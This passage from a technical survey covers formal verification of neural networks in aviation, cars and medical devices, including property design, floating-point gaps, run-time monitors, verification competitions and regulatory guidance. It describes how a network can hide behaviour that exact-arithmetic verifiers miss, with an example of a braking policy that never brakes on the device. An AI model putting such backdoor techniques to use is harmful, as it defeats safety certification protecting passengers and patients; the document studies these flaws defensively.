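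Estimating an aircraft's braking distance, another Airbus application, requires different numbers. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial talk, uses this application as an example of both ordinary safety properties and hyperproperties. A 5% stability limit would be wrong because braking distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that lands at 70 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1,225 m to stop, but one that lands 5% faster needs about 1,351 m, or 10% more.

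Monotonicity is a better fit for this task. All else being equal, a higher landing speed must never give a shorter estimated distance. The accuracy postcondition should also be one-sided, or at least stricter on underestimates, because underestimating the distance by 100 m can put an aircraft off the end of the runway, while an overestimate of the same size may only restrict which runways it can use.

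### A medical example: insulin dosing

The same path works for a device that gives insulin to a person with diabetes. Insulin lowers the level of glucose in the blood, and too much of it can cause unconsciousness or death. Suppose a policy reads the current glucose level g, in mg/dL, and the amount of insulin a that is still active in the body. The system requirement is that the device must not push glucose below 70. If a clinician judges that one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by at most 50, the property for a dose π(g, a) is

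for all g and a in the ODD with g − 50a ≥ 70, g − 50(a + π(g, a)) ≥ 70.

At a glucose level of g = 180 with no active insulin (a = 0), the largest permitted dose is (180 − 70)/50 = 2.2 units. A second rule must require a dose of zero when g − 50a is already below 70.

Leaving out *a*, the insulin still active from earlier doses, would make the rule dangerous. A dose of 2 units at a level of 180 looks safe, since it should bring the level down to 80. But insulin takes hours to act, so the level may still be near 180 five minutes later, and the policy could give another 2 units. The rule depends just as heavily on the assumption that each unit lowers glucose by 50. If a patient's glucose falls by 80 per unit, a dose of 2.2 units would take the level from 180 to 4, and the verifier would still report a valid proof. Engineers also need a rule that requires a dose when glucose is very high, to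 exclude a policy that never gives insulin.

Some devices instead use a network to predict glucose, then choose a dose based on its predictions. The natural property to check is monotonicity, meaning that more insulin, with everything else unchanged, never raises the predicted glucose. A network trained on patient records could learn the opposite, because people often inject insulin before a meal and their glucose rises after they eat. A controller that relied on such a network could give insulin to someone whose glucose is already low. Checking monotonicity would find this fault, which ordinary accuracy tests could miss because the network might still predict well on past records.

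### Languages for writing properties

Even a correct rule can change meaning when it is encoded for a verifier, because networks usually take normalised inputs instead of physical values. Suppose engineers normalise temperature by subtracting 60 °C and dividing by 20, so that 90 °C becomes 1.5. A 5% change in the physical reading is 4.5 °C, but a 5% change in the normalised value is equivalent to only 1.5 °C. At 60 °C, the normalised value is zero, so a 5% change in it is also zero. Ducoffe and colleagues' networks also take normalised loads, so the meaning of their 5% depends on how Airbus normalised them.

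Several languages let engineers write a property in a more readable form, which a program then translates. In DNNV, a toolbox that connects to several verifiers, local robustness takes about a dozen lines of Python-like code. The published example has a default radius of 1.0, and the effect of that radius depends on the pixel units. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the region contains nearly every possible image, so almost any useful classifier would fail the check. If pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, the region contains only the original image because the inequality is strict, so every classifier would pass.

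Vehicle goes further by letting an engineer write the property in physical units and include the normalisation in the specification. It then generates the verifier's queries, and it can also turn the property into a training objective. CAISAR, a platform from Alberti and colleagues, uses WhyML, a language from an established tool for proving ordinary programs correct. It can pass the property to any of several verifiers. Both tools reduce the risk of translation errors, including errors in the negation that VNN-LIB requires engineers to write by hand.

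The choice of language also affects which properties people can write. Earlier competitions used a version of VNN-LIB that could not express some formulas, so researchers built those formulas into the network. A power-grid benchmark has extra layers that compute how far a solution violates the laws of electricity, because the format had no sines or cosines. An aircraft-taxiing benchmark passes the inputs through to the output so that the property can compare them. An error in these extra layers is an error in the specification, but a reviewer who reads only the property file will not see it. In 2026, every benchmark in the competition's main track also came in the more expressive VNN-LIB 2.0, though tools fell back on the old version when the new one contained something they did not support.

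### Inferred and machine-drafted properties

Engineers can also extract candidate properties from the trained model. Cofer's list of tools for aviation includes finding patterns of neuron decisions that guarantee a desirable output, like the activation patterns that Geng and colleagues verified. Methods that divide the input space into boxes can produce more readable rules, such as "when vibration is below 0.3 and temperature is below 90 °C, the estimate is above 400 hours".

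An inferred rule, like an activation pattern, describes only what the model does, so it is mainly useful for review. A bearing specialist who reads the rule above may know of a kind of damage that is quiet and cool at first, and so discover a requirement that nobody had written down. Engineers should record an inferred rule as a requirement only after a specialist has accepted it for reasons that do not depend on the model.

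Language models can draft formal properties from plain-language requirements, but much of the difficulty is that the requirements are ambiguous. For example, "Sensor noise must not change the estimate much" does not specify whether one sensor or all of them may be noisy, whether the noise is a percentage or a fixed amount, or how much change is too much. If a model fills in these details without reporting them, it may produce a well-formed property that nobody intended. It is safer for the model to list its choices and the alternatives so that an engineer can decide.

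If each drafted formula has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a set of 40 has only a 13% chance of being entirely correct. Before seeing each draft, engineers can write a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail, then use them to catch many of these mistakes. A second model can also help by translating the formula back into plain language, although both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

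### A checklist for engineers

1. **Hazard:** Name the harm that the property helps to prevent. If there is none, record the property as a general quality check.
2. **Other safeguards:** List the inspections, monitors and backup systems that would limit the harm if the model were wrong.
3. **Conditions:** Compare the precondition with both the ODD and the training data. Look for situations that the property covers but the training data or simulator rarely includes.
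4. **Time:** Ask whether one bad output can cause the harm. If it builds up over several decisions, use a closed-loop property or add an input that records past actions.
5. **Numbers:** For every constant, write down its unit, its source and the person who approved it. Mark any that somebody chose to make the proof succeed.
6. **Direction:** Decide whether errors in one direction are worse, and set the limits accordingly.
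7. **Correct answers:** Test the property on the original simulation, a trusted table or recorded cases with known outcomes. If correct answers break it, change the property before retraining the model.
8. **Empty or trivial rules:** Find at least one realistic input that meets the precondition. Then confirm that a model with a constant output, and one with a deliberately planted fault, fail at least one property in the set.
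9. **Translation:** Check the normalisation and the negation by running a few known passing and failing cases through the final file.
10. **Coverage:** Record which requirements have no property and which parts of the ODD no property covers. NASA researchers list coverage of requirements as assurance evidence, but do not set how much evidence a given level of criticality needs, so the team must agree on this with the regulator.
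11. **Results:** Report the numbers of proved, refuted and undecided cases separately. Have someone outside the team review every property that changed after a counterexample.

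## Does a proof about the model hold for the deployed system?

A verifier proves a property of the function that a model file describes, but the car or aircraft runs compiled code on a particular chip. That code rounds its results, reads scaled sensor values and may later receive new weights. Among the resulting differences, Cordeiro and colleagues name an implementation gap between the verified model and the running program, and an embedding gap between the physical quantities in a requirement and the lists of numbers that a network reads.

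### Rounding

Most devices store a network's numbers in 32-bit floating point, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every operation. Most verifiers instead assume exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives an example with SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003, so a proof that it never decreases would not hold on the device. A drop this small matters only if later calculations amplify it.

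The order in which a device does its arithmetic can also change the result. In exact arithmetic, the sum s = 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 8 apart, so a device that adds from left to right loses the 1 and gets 0, while a device that cancels the large numbers first gets 1. An attacker could exploit this by adding 100 × (1 − s) to a braking policy's no-brake score. A verifier using exact arithmetic would calculate that the extra term is always zero, but on the device that adds from left to right, the term would be 100 and the car would never brake.

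*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász and colleagues, 2025) tested several well-known verifiers on networks with hidden behaviour triggered by the order or precision of the device's arithmetic, and found all of them vulnerable. Some verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but this only ensures that they correctly bound the network's exact output. The device's output can still fall outside those bounds.

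Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters in networks that, unlike these, were not built to deceive. He used the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, whose code is formally verified and computes with exact fractions. On three image networks, he found false certificates only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small for an ordinary image file to record. His search of 8-bit images at the usual radii found none.

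Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found an image within the certified radius that the device labels differently from the original. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. Rounding therefore seems to be a serious threat to robustness proofs when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, but only a minor one when a team trained the network itself.

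Murray's remedy is a stricter test. The original certifier requires the top score to lead every other score by more than Lε, where L is a Lipschitz bound on the lead. The new test requires more than Lε + E, where E bounds the rounding error for every input within ε of the original. With L = 2, ε = 0.3 and E = 0.05, the required lead rises from 0.6 to 0.65. On five of six networks, the stricter test lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46% to 19%, although measuring the rounding error beforehand with a more precise run of the network raised it to 33%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified no inputs. It also assumes that the device follows the standard rounding rules, but some software doesn't follow them for very small numbers.

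### Verifying the code

A more direct remedy is to verify the program that the device will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests this on 912 small C programs, from single functions to whole networks, with correct verdicts known in advance. Eight general-purpose software verifiers had 15 minutes for each program. On average, they gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

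CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but it also reported faults in 121 programs that had none. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring ten faulty programs safe. ESBMC solved 162 problems with no wrong verdicts. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers but only 3% of those about networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. Newer versions are not consistently better. The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 problems with ten wrong verdicts, and the 2026 version solved 114 with none.

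Translating networks into C also showed that verifiers can wrongly refute a property. For two of 208 properties that ordinary verifiers had refuted, the researchers could not reproduce any of the counterexamples in the C program. Engineers should therefore replay each counterexample on the deployed code before they retrain a network to remove it.

Quantised networks avoid some of these problems by using small whole numbers, often 8 bits long. Whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the available range. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate the device's exact integer arithmetic into an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle. But quantising changes the weights. If the available values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.304 becomes 0.30, so a proof about the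 original network does not apply to the quantised one. Engineers have to verify the quantised version, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that this requires different methods from those in mainstream verifiers.

### Metres and scaled numbers

Suppose a requirement says that a car must brake if the gap to the car ahead is at most 30 m. The network reads a scaled value, z = (d − 50)/25, where d is the gap in metres. Gaps from 0 to 30 m correspond to values of z from −2 to −0.8, so the property should cover that range. A wrong constant can spoil the proof in two places:

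- **In the property:** an engineer divides by 20 instead of 25, and the verifier proves the rule for z from −2.5 to −1. In the car, z = −1 means a gap of 25 m. The proved rule is therefore "brake if the gap is at most 25 m", and nobody has checked gaps between 25 and 30 m.
- **In the car:** the property is right, but the car's software divides by 20. The proof now covers gaps from 10 to 34 m. A gap of 8 m becomes z = −2.1, which is outside the proved range, so the proof does not cover the last 10 m before a collision.

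The verifier's answer is correct in both cases. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a full argument needs three proofs. Neural network verifiers supply only the first, which shows that the network satisfies a rule about scaled numbers. The second shows that this rule and the conversion code together imply a rule about physical quantities, and the third shows that the physical rule makes the whole program safe.

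Vehicle, the specification language that accepts physical units, can generate the scaled rule and pass the result to Agda, a tool for writing and checking proofs about programs. Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no other language that addressed the embedding gap. But Vehicle works with far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, and a team needs somebody who can write the remaining proofs. The constants in the specification could still differ from those in the car. An easier safeguard is to make the scaling the network's first layer. The verified and deployed files then contain the same constant, and the property can be written in metres.

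Categorical inputs can also lead a verifier to return counterexamples that no real input produces. If "no" is encoded as 0 and "yes" as 1, for example, a verifier that allows every value in between may return a counterexample at 0.5. Checking 0 and 1 as separate cases avoids this, but ten such inputs can require 1,024 cases.

### Files that leave details open

Most verifiers read networks in ONNX, a common file format in which Alberti and colleagues count 193 types of operation. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no formula. For other operations, it refers readers to software libraries such as NumPy. A tool that adds the list (1, 2) to each row of a 2 × 2 table of zeros gets the rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), while a tool that adds it to each column gets (1, 1) and (2, 2). NumPy's rules settle this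 case, but if the developers of a verifier and of a device read such rules differently, the proof will be about a different function from the one the device runs.

ONNX also doesn't specify the order of additions. Some graphics processors select from several convolution algorithms while running, so the same file can give slightly different results on the same machine. Engineers can remove this variation, but according to *TAO* (2025), doing so substantially slows computation and takes substantial engineering work. *TAO* proposes tolerating small differences instead.

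The first version of VNN-LIB, the format for properties, had no formal definition of even its own grammar. Roy and colleagues explain that a VNN-LIB property refers to a network in a separate file so that tools can verify the model that engineers will deploy, rather than a copy written for the verifier. The meaning of the property therefore depends on ONNX, which has no formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each file computes) and keeps changing. VNN-LIB 2.0 has to allow for those changes without needing a new version each time.

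*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) reports that a working group called SONNX is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls this promising but says its practical value depends on qualified import tools and code generators, meaning ones that have passed aviation's own checks. The estimator's developers instead pass the network on in ordinary ONNX, rebuild the algorithm in Scade, a modelling tool for safety-critical software, and copy the weights across with a Python script. This makes the calculation explicit, but somebody has to rebuild each new type of network and check the script.

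### Inputs outside the precondition

Even a perfect implementation has no guarantee for inputs outside the precondition P. Engineers usually assume that such inputs will not occur. No verifier can prove this, because it depends on weather, traffic and sensors. A monitor turns the assumption into a test that the system runs on every input x:

if x is in P, use f(x); otherwise, use b(x),

where f is the network and b is a cautious fallback, such as braking gently or alerting a pilot. If a verifier has proved that f is acceptable throughout P, and engineers have shown that b is acceptable everywhere else, then every output is acceptable, whichever inputs arrive. The argument now depends on several facts about the monitor:

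- It accepts only inputs that the proof covers, after scaling and rounding.
- It finishes before anything acts on the network's output.
- It keeps working when the network or its computer fails.
- The readings are true. If the radar reports a gap of 25 m when the real gap is 10 m, the monitor will accept the input.

When there are only a few numerical inputs, the monitor is a handful of comparisons that a person can check line by line. However, the ODD may include conditions that no input measures. For example, a monitor that receives only distance and speed cannot detect ice on the road.

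For images, engineers often want to detect anything unlike the training data, and Cofer includes such detectors among his tools for aviation. They are statistical, so they make mistakes. Suppose one image in 1,000 is outside the ODD and the detector misses 5% of these. One image in 20,000 then reaches the network without a warning, and the proof doesn't cover it. If the detector also rejects 1% of ordinary images, a camera taking ten images a second will trigger the fallback every ten seconds on average. A less sensitive detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more unfamiliar images.

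### Retraining

A proof applies to one set of weights, so it no longer covers the model after any retraining. Zangooei and colleagues found that some properties they had proved for a video-streaming policy failed after further training. Repeating the original training can also produce different weights, because random starting weights, the order of the data and differences between computers all affect the result. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which running the same training on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9%.

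The team should therefore verify every new version before release and store a checksum of the weights with each proof, so that nobody can attach it to the wrong file. The time this takes depends on the property. At the speeds that Murray reports, recertifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images takes about 76 seconds on a laptop. Closed-loop proofs can take hours, and a new network may fail verification even if it is more accurate than the old one. The team must then retrain it, narrow the property or keep the old network. A system that learns while in use would need a new proof before each update took effect.

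### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance avoids this dependence on the weights by using a monitor to check each action the network proposes. If the action is unsafe, a simpler trusted controller takes over. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. It cites a system that uses the same principle to keep aircraft from hitting the ground, though that system contains no machine learning.

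For the car that brakes too weakly for an obstacle 60 m away, the monitor can run the stopping-distance test before each decision takes effect. The policy makes its third decision when the car is 26 m from the obstacle and moving at 14 m/s, and that decision fails the test. The trusted controller then brakes at the full 4 m/s² and stops the car in 24.5 m, 1.5 m short of the obstacle. This method works for any policy, including a newly retrained one.

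But the margin is small. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late and the car keeps its speed in the meantime, it travels another 2.8 m and hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The monitor must therefore allow for delays. ASTM's *F3269-21* (2021), a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, includes a worked example of timing requirements.

Collins Aerospace and Boeing demonstrated the method in flight with two small aircraft and a collision-avoidance network. Cofer describes a system in which the network and a backup planner each produce a plan for avoiding the other aircraft, whose position arrives by radio. Collins software predicts both aircraft's paths under each plan, assesses them, and selects the plan to fly. The tests included encounters from various directions, a moving patch of bad weather and a deliberately defective network. Collins Aerospace reports that in an earlier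 demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system, the monitor intervened when a learned component had a simulated defect.

The flight demonstration is a useful example because Marabou had found faults in Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which does not turn away from an incoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor can guard against such a fault even if nobody knows about it in advance. But Cofer's presentation does not report minimum separations, false alarms or missed alarms, so it shows that the design can be built and flown but not how reliable it is. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends formally verifying the surrounding architecture. This is likely to be easier than verifying the network because people write the architecture's rules explicitly.

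The safeguard also relies on assumptions about the world. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examines a hypothetical flight test in which a network flies an aircraft into formation behind another. The safeguard must prevent collisions for "reasonable" speeds, turn rates and altitudes of the lead aircraft, so engineers have to decide what counts as reasonable. The plan includes tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network so that engineers can trigger the safeguard on purpose. It also includes a human safety pilot as the final backup.

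The June 2026 FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* assesses run-time assurance and contingency management (planning how to respond when something goes wrong). It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring, and concludes that assurance methods and certification still need significant advances. The project ended in September 2024, so the report may not reflect the newest tools.

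Run-time assurance is hardest to apply when the system relies on the network for perception. A trusted braking controller can stop for an obstacle only if something other than the network can detect it. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical aircraft that uses three cameras and neural networks to find the centre of the runway after landing. Comparing the three estimates could reveal a fault in one camera, but if snow hides the centre line from all of them, the estimates may agree and still be wrong. A monitor would need another source of position data, such as satellite navigation, accurate enough to keep the aircraft on the runway.

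## How do the properties that tools check compare with what certifiers and operators ask for?

A proof about a deployed model helps with certification only if it supports a claim the regulator cares about. The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, is a good guide to what tools check. Regulators set out what they want in guidance, draft standards and the few approvals they have granted.

### What the competition checks

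A benchmark in VNN-COMP is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues explain that a benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams that enter tools vote for it, and the extended track if at least one does. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The table sorts these and the 30 benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by kind of property.

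| Kind of property | 2025, regular | 2025, extended | 2026, both tracks | Problems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 6 | 4 | 11 | 2,227 |
| Rule from an application | 6 | 2 | 8 | 684 |
| Test of the verifier itself | 3 | 1 | 4 | 312 |
| No description in the reports | 1 | 2 | 7 | 395 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 30 | 3,618 |

Seven of the ten robustness benchmarks in 2025 change pixels directly. The other three use changes that mean something to a person: moving a camera, slanting a handwritten digit, or rewording a sentence.

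The eight benchmarks with application rules cover aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), bearing life, power grids, computer systems such as database indexes, the safety of control systems, the stability of a quadrotor, aircraft taxiing and image generation. Some are borderline examples of application rules. The bearing benchmark includes local stability properties. The taxiing benchmark requires a controller to stay close to a simpler linear model, which helps an analyst but is not a safety rule. The image benchmark checks that a generated picture shows a car at the requested distance.

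Local robustness has only a narrow lead in the number of benchmarks, but it accounts for 62% of the problems in 2026, compared with 19% for application rules. Nearly half of the robustness problems come from one benchmark about sentences. The competition gives every benchmark the same weight in the final score, so a benchmark with more problems does not earn a team more points.

The people who build verifiers also supply many of the benchmarks. In 2025, 12 of the 22 benchmarks with a description came from teams that had entered a tool, including seven from the team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Collins Aerospace was the only company among the proposers. Regulators and operators can't vote on which benchmarks are used unless they enter a tool, so the selection mostly reflects what tool developers find interesting and feasible.

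Proposers also adjust the benchmarks to make the problems suitably hard. For the power-grid benchmark, they changed the size of the disturbance and the permitted violation until a standard attack no longer found a counterexample easily. For CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, they removed the images that a basic method could already verify. These choices make the contest better, but a grid operator would set the permitted violation according to what the equipment can withstand.

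The camera benchmark, MetaRoom, includes movements far smaller than a user needs to cover, such as shifts of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and rotations of 0.00025°. A robot's camera will move by more than these amounts whenever the robot drives over a bump. The rotation is also a twenty-thousandth of the 5° that Durand and colleagues tested.

### From a legal duty to a box of numbers

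The sentence benchmark, safeNLP, was motivated by European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked, and by the aim of stopping medical chatbots from giving harmful advice. A classifier could help meet the disclosure requirement by recognising questions such as "Are you a robot?", so that the chatbot gives an approved answer.

The proposers turn this into a property in four steps:

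1. They take a sentence that the classifier should recognise and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it.
2. A separate network turns each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding.
3. They draw the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.
4. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

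The box covers infinitely many points, but a new rewording can easily fall outside it. Suppose there are n variants and a new one comes from the same source. In any single dimension, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, and it lies outside the box only if it is the smallest or the largest. It therefore lies inside with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). If the 30 dimensions varied independently, the new variant would lie inside the whole box with probability

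((n − 1)/(n + 1))³⁰.

This is about 5% for 20 variants and 55% for 100. Real embeddings are not fully independent, so the true figures will differ. Still, a box around a few dozen variants may miss many ordinary ways of asking the question. The proof also doesn't cover the embedding network. If that network maps "Am I talking to a person?" to a distant point, the classifier may miss the question even though the verifier proved every property.

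### How well the tools did in 2026

The regular track grew to 24 benchmarks in 2026, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of its 3,373 problems, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%, so nearly half of the problems no longer require advanced methods.

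Four new benchmarks used only VNN-LIB 2.0, the more expressive property format. Judging by their names, one checks monotonicity of ACAS Xu networks, one compares ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, and one concerns a cruise control with nonlinear formulas. These properties seem closer to what an engineer would want to know than how a network responds to changed pixels. None of the benchmarks got votes from half of the teams, so all four went into the extended track, where only six tools scored. α,β-CROWN had the top score on every extended benchmark, but scores are relative to the best tool, so they don't show how many of the problems it solved.

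A certifier who accepts a proof also has to trust the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave an incorrect result or failed to supply a counterexample at least once. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, did so 94 times. Vibecheck had no such results.

Some disagreements come from tiny differences in the output. The organisers scored the 2025 results twice, once accepting only exact counterexamples and once allowing a tolerance of a millionth. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results for SobolBox, the tool that relies on sampling, from 55 to 437. The verdicts on those 382 extra problems depended on a difference that would rarely matter in use. Since 2026, only an exact counterexample can overrule a reported proof. An engineer can avoid most such cases by adding a margin to the property, for example by requiring the right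 label to score at least 0.1 higher than any other.

### What EASA asks for

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the European and American approaches to machine learning in aircraft. The European regulator, EASA, writes general guidance first and then approves applications under it. The guidance centres on learning assurance, the planned work that gives enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough beyond its training data and be robust enough.

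For ordinary software, engineers trace each part of the code back to a requirement. They cannot do this for the weights of a network, so EASA sets objectives for the data, the training and the finished model instead:

- **Data (DM-07 and DM-08):** define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data means for the task, then check the data against it.
- **Performance (LM-02 and LM-05):** choose suitable measures and test the model on independent data that reflects real operation.
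- **Generalisation (LM-04):** give numerical bounds on how well the model will do on new inputs.
- **Deployment (LM-06):** document every change between the trained model and the one in the aircraft, and show that none makes its behaviour worse.

Robustness here covers both local robustness and sensible behaviour in adverse or unusual conditions. EASA also asks for explanations that pilots and engineers can understand, and for recordings that investigators can use after an accident.

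Bezzecchi and colleagues describe formal methods as one of several emerging ways of meeting these objectives, alongside monitors and automatically generated tests. The ForMuLA project on bearings explored the use of formal methods. For generalisation, applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. A proved bound on the error throughout a region, of the kind Clavière describes, would fit LM-04 well. A list of images with certified robustness covers only the surroundings of those images, so it would not fit well.

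The second issue of EASA's concept paper (2024) lists robustness and the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges. It offers a first set of objectives for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but is not yet definitive guidance.

In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). EASA wrote it in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, and describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

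In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment by August 12. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or not involved during the operation at all. Adding reinforcement learning matters for policies such as Boeing's collision-avoidance network because the earlier guidance concentrated on supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still called the third issue a proposal.

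### What the FAA asks for

The FAA starts from individual applications and expects general standards to follow. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants will have to set requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them.

| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | What a verifier can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Little, since running the model on the data is enough |
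| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operating conditions (intended) and outside them (unintended) | Rules for both, if somebody can write them |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | An upper limit, if the correct answers are known |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Bounds on probability, if the input distribution is known |
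| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Local robustness or a Lipschitz bound |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | Nothing, since this concerns the data and not the model |

Sensitivity is the only one of the six that closely matches the most common property in the competition. A proof can also bound expected error indirectly. If a verifier proves that the error is at most 5 for every input, the average error is also at most 5, whatever inputs the aircraft meets. But this bound may be far above the actual average, because a model with a worst error of 5 could easily have an average error of 0.3.

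Engineers can check data completeness without a verifier. If a model has five inputs and they divide the range of each into ten parts, they need at least one example for each of the 100,000 combinations, except those that cannot occur. This is easy when a program can generate the examples but expensive when each one requires a flight.

The FAA's emphasis on the finished model suits formal verification, because a proof is evidence about the network itself. Many of EASA's objectives instead concern how developers collected the data and trained the model. But the FAA has not needed formal proofs so far.

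### The cruise-level adviser

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose the function partly because a mistake would do little harm. Aviation software is graded from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. This function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

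Collins gave the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- the design of the network, its purpose and the conditions in which it operates;
- the training data, including how Collins collected and prepared it, and the training process;
- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements on the function.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing regulations, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document for resolving certification questions that its rules do not yet cover. The network had to meet the full requirements for its level, even though it was only part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list no formal proof among the evidence.

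A proof would be possible in principle, because the original algorithm supplies correct answers. Suppose f(x) is the network's altitude for situation x and r(x) is the algorithm's. An engineer might require

for all x in the ODD, |f(x) − r(x)| ≤ 2,000 feet.

This is a poor rule because it can reject good recommendations and accept useless ones. If the algorithm recommends 37,000 feet and the network 33,000, the network fails. Yet the aircraft might burn 2,400 kg of fuel an hour at the higher altitude and 2,410 kg at the lower one, only 0.4% more. If the aircraft is too heavy to fly above 37,500 feet, a recommendation of 38,500 passes the rule but is useless. Two better rules would limit the extra fuel to 1% and forbid any altitude above the aircraft's ceiling. The first is harder to verify because the specification must include a fuel model, but it describes what an airline wants from the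 function.

### A common standard for aviation

A joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing a common standard so that manufacturers won't have to certify each system twice, with different evidence for each of the two regulators. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the draft as a development process for machine learning that sits between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. It covers requirements, data, model design, verification and deployment on the aircraft's computer.

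The first issue was planned for mid-2026 and was to cover only levels C and D. The group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA is also initially accepting only applications whose machine learning parts contain nothing at level A or B. Proofs would be most valuable at those two levels, where a failure could kill people and testing alone cannot show a low enough failure rate. A collision-avoidance system like ACAS Xu would probably need a higher level than C, so its networks, the most heavily studied in the field, are likely to fall outside the first issue.

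EASA worries that the draft will arrive too late to support the agency's rules, and wants it to cover both aircraft and air traffic management. The FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model.

### Cars, medical devices and their users

The aviation group drew on guidance from other industries, including AMLAS and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI, in December 2024. It addresses the risk that an AI component malfunctions or that its output is not good enough. Developers derive the component's requirements from the safety needs of the vehicle, then argue, with evidence, that the component meets them. A proof can be part of that evidence, but the argument must also cover the choice of data and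 what happens after release.

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The regulators ask for data that represents the intended patients, tests in clinically relevant conditions and monitoring of models in use. One principle concerns how well the clinician and the model perform together. This cannot be expressed as a property of the network alone, because a network that finds 95% of tumours may help little if doctors ignore its warnings.

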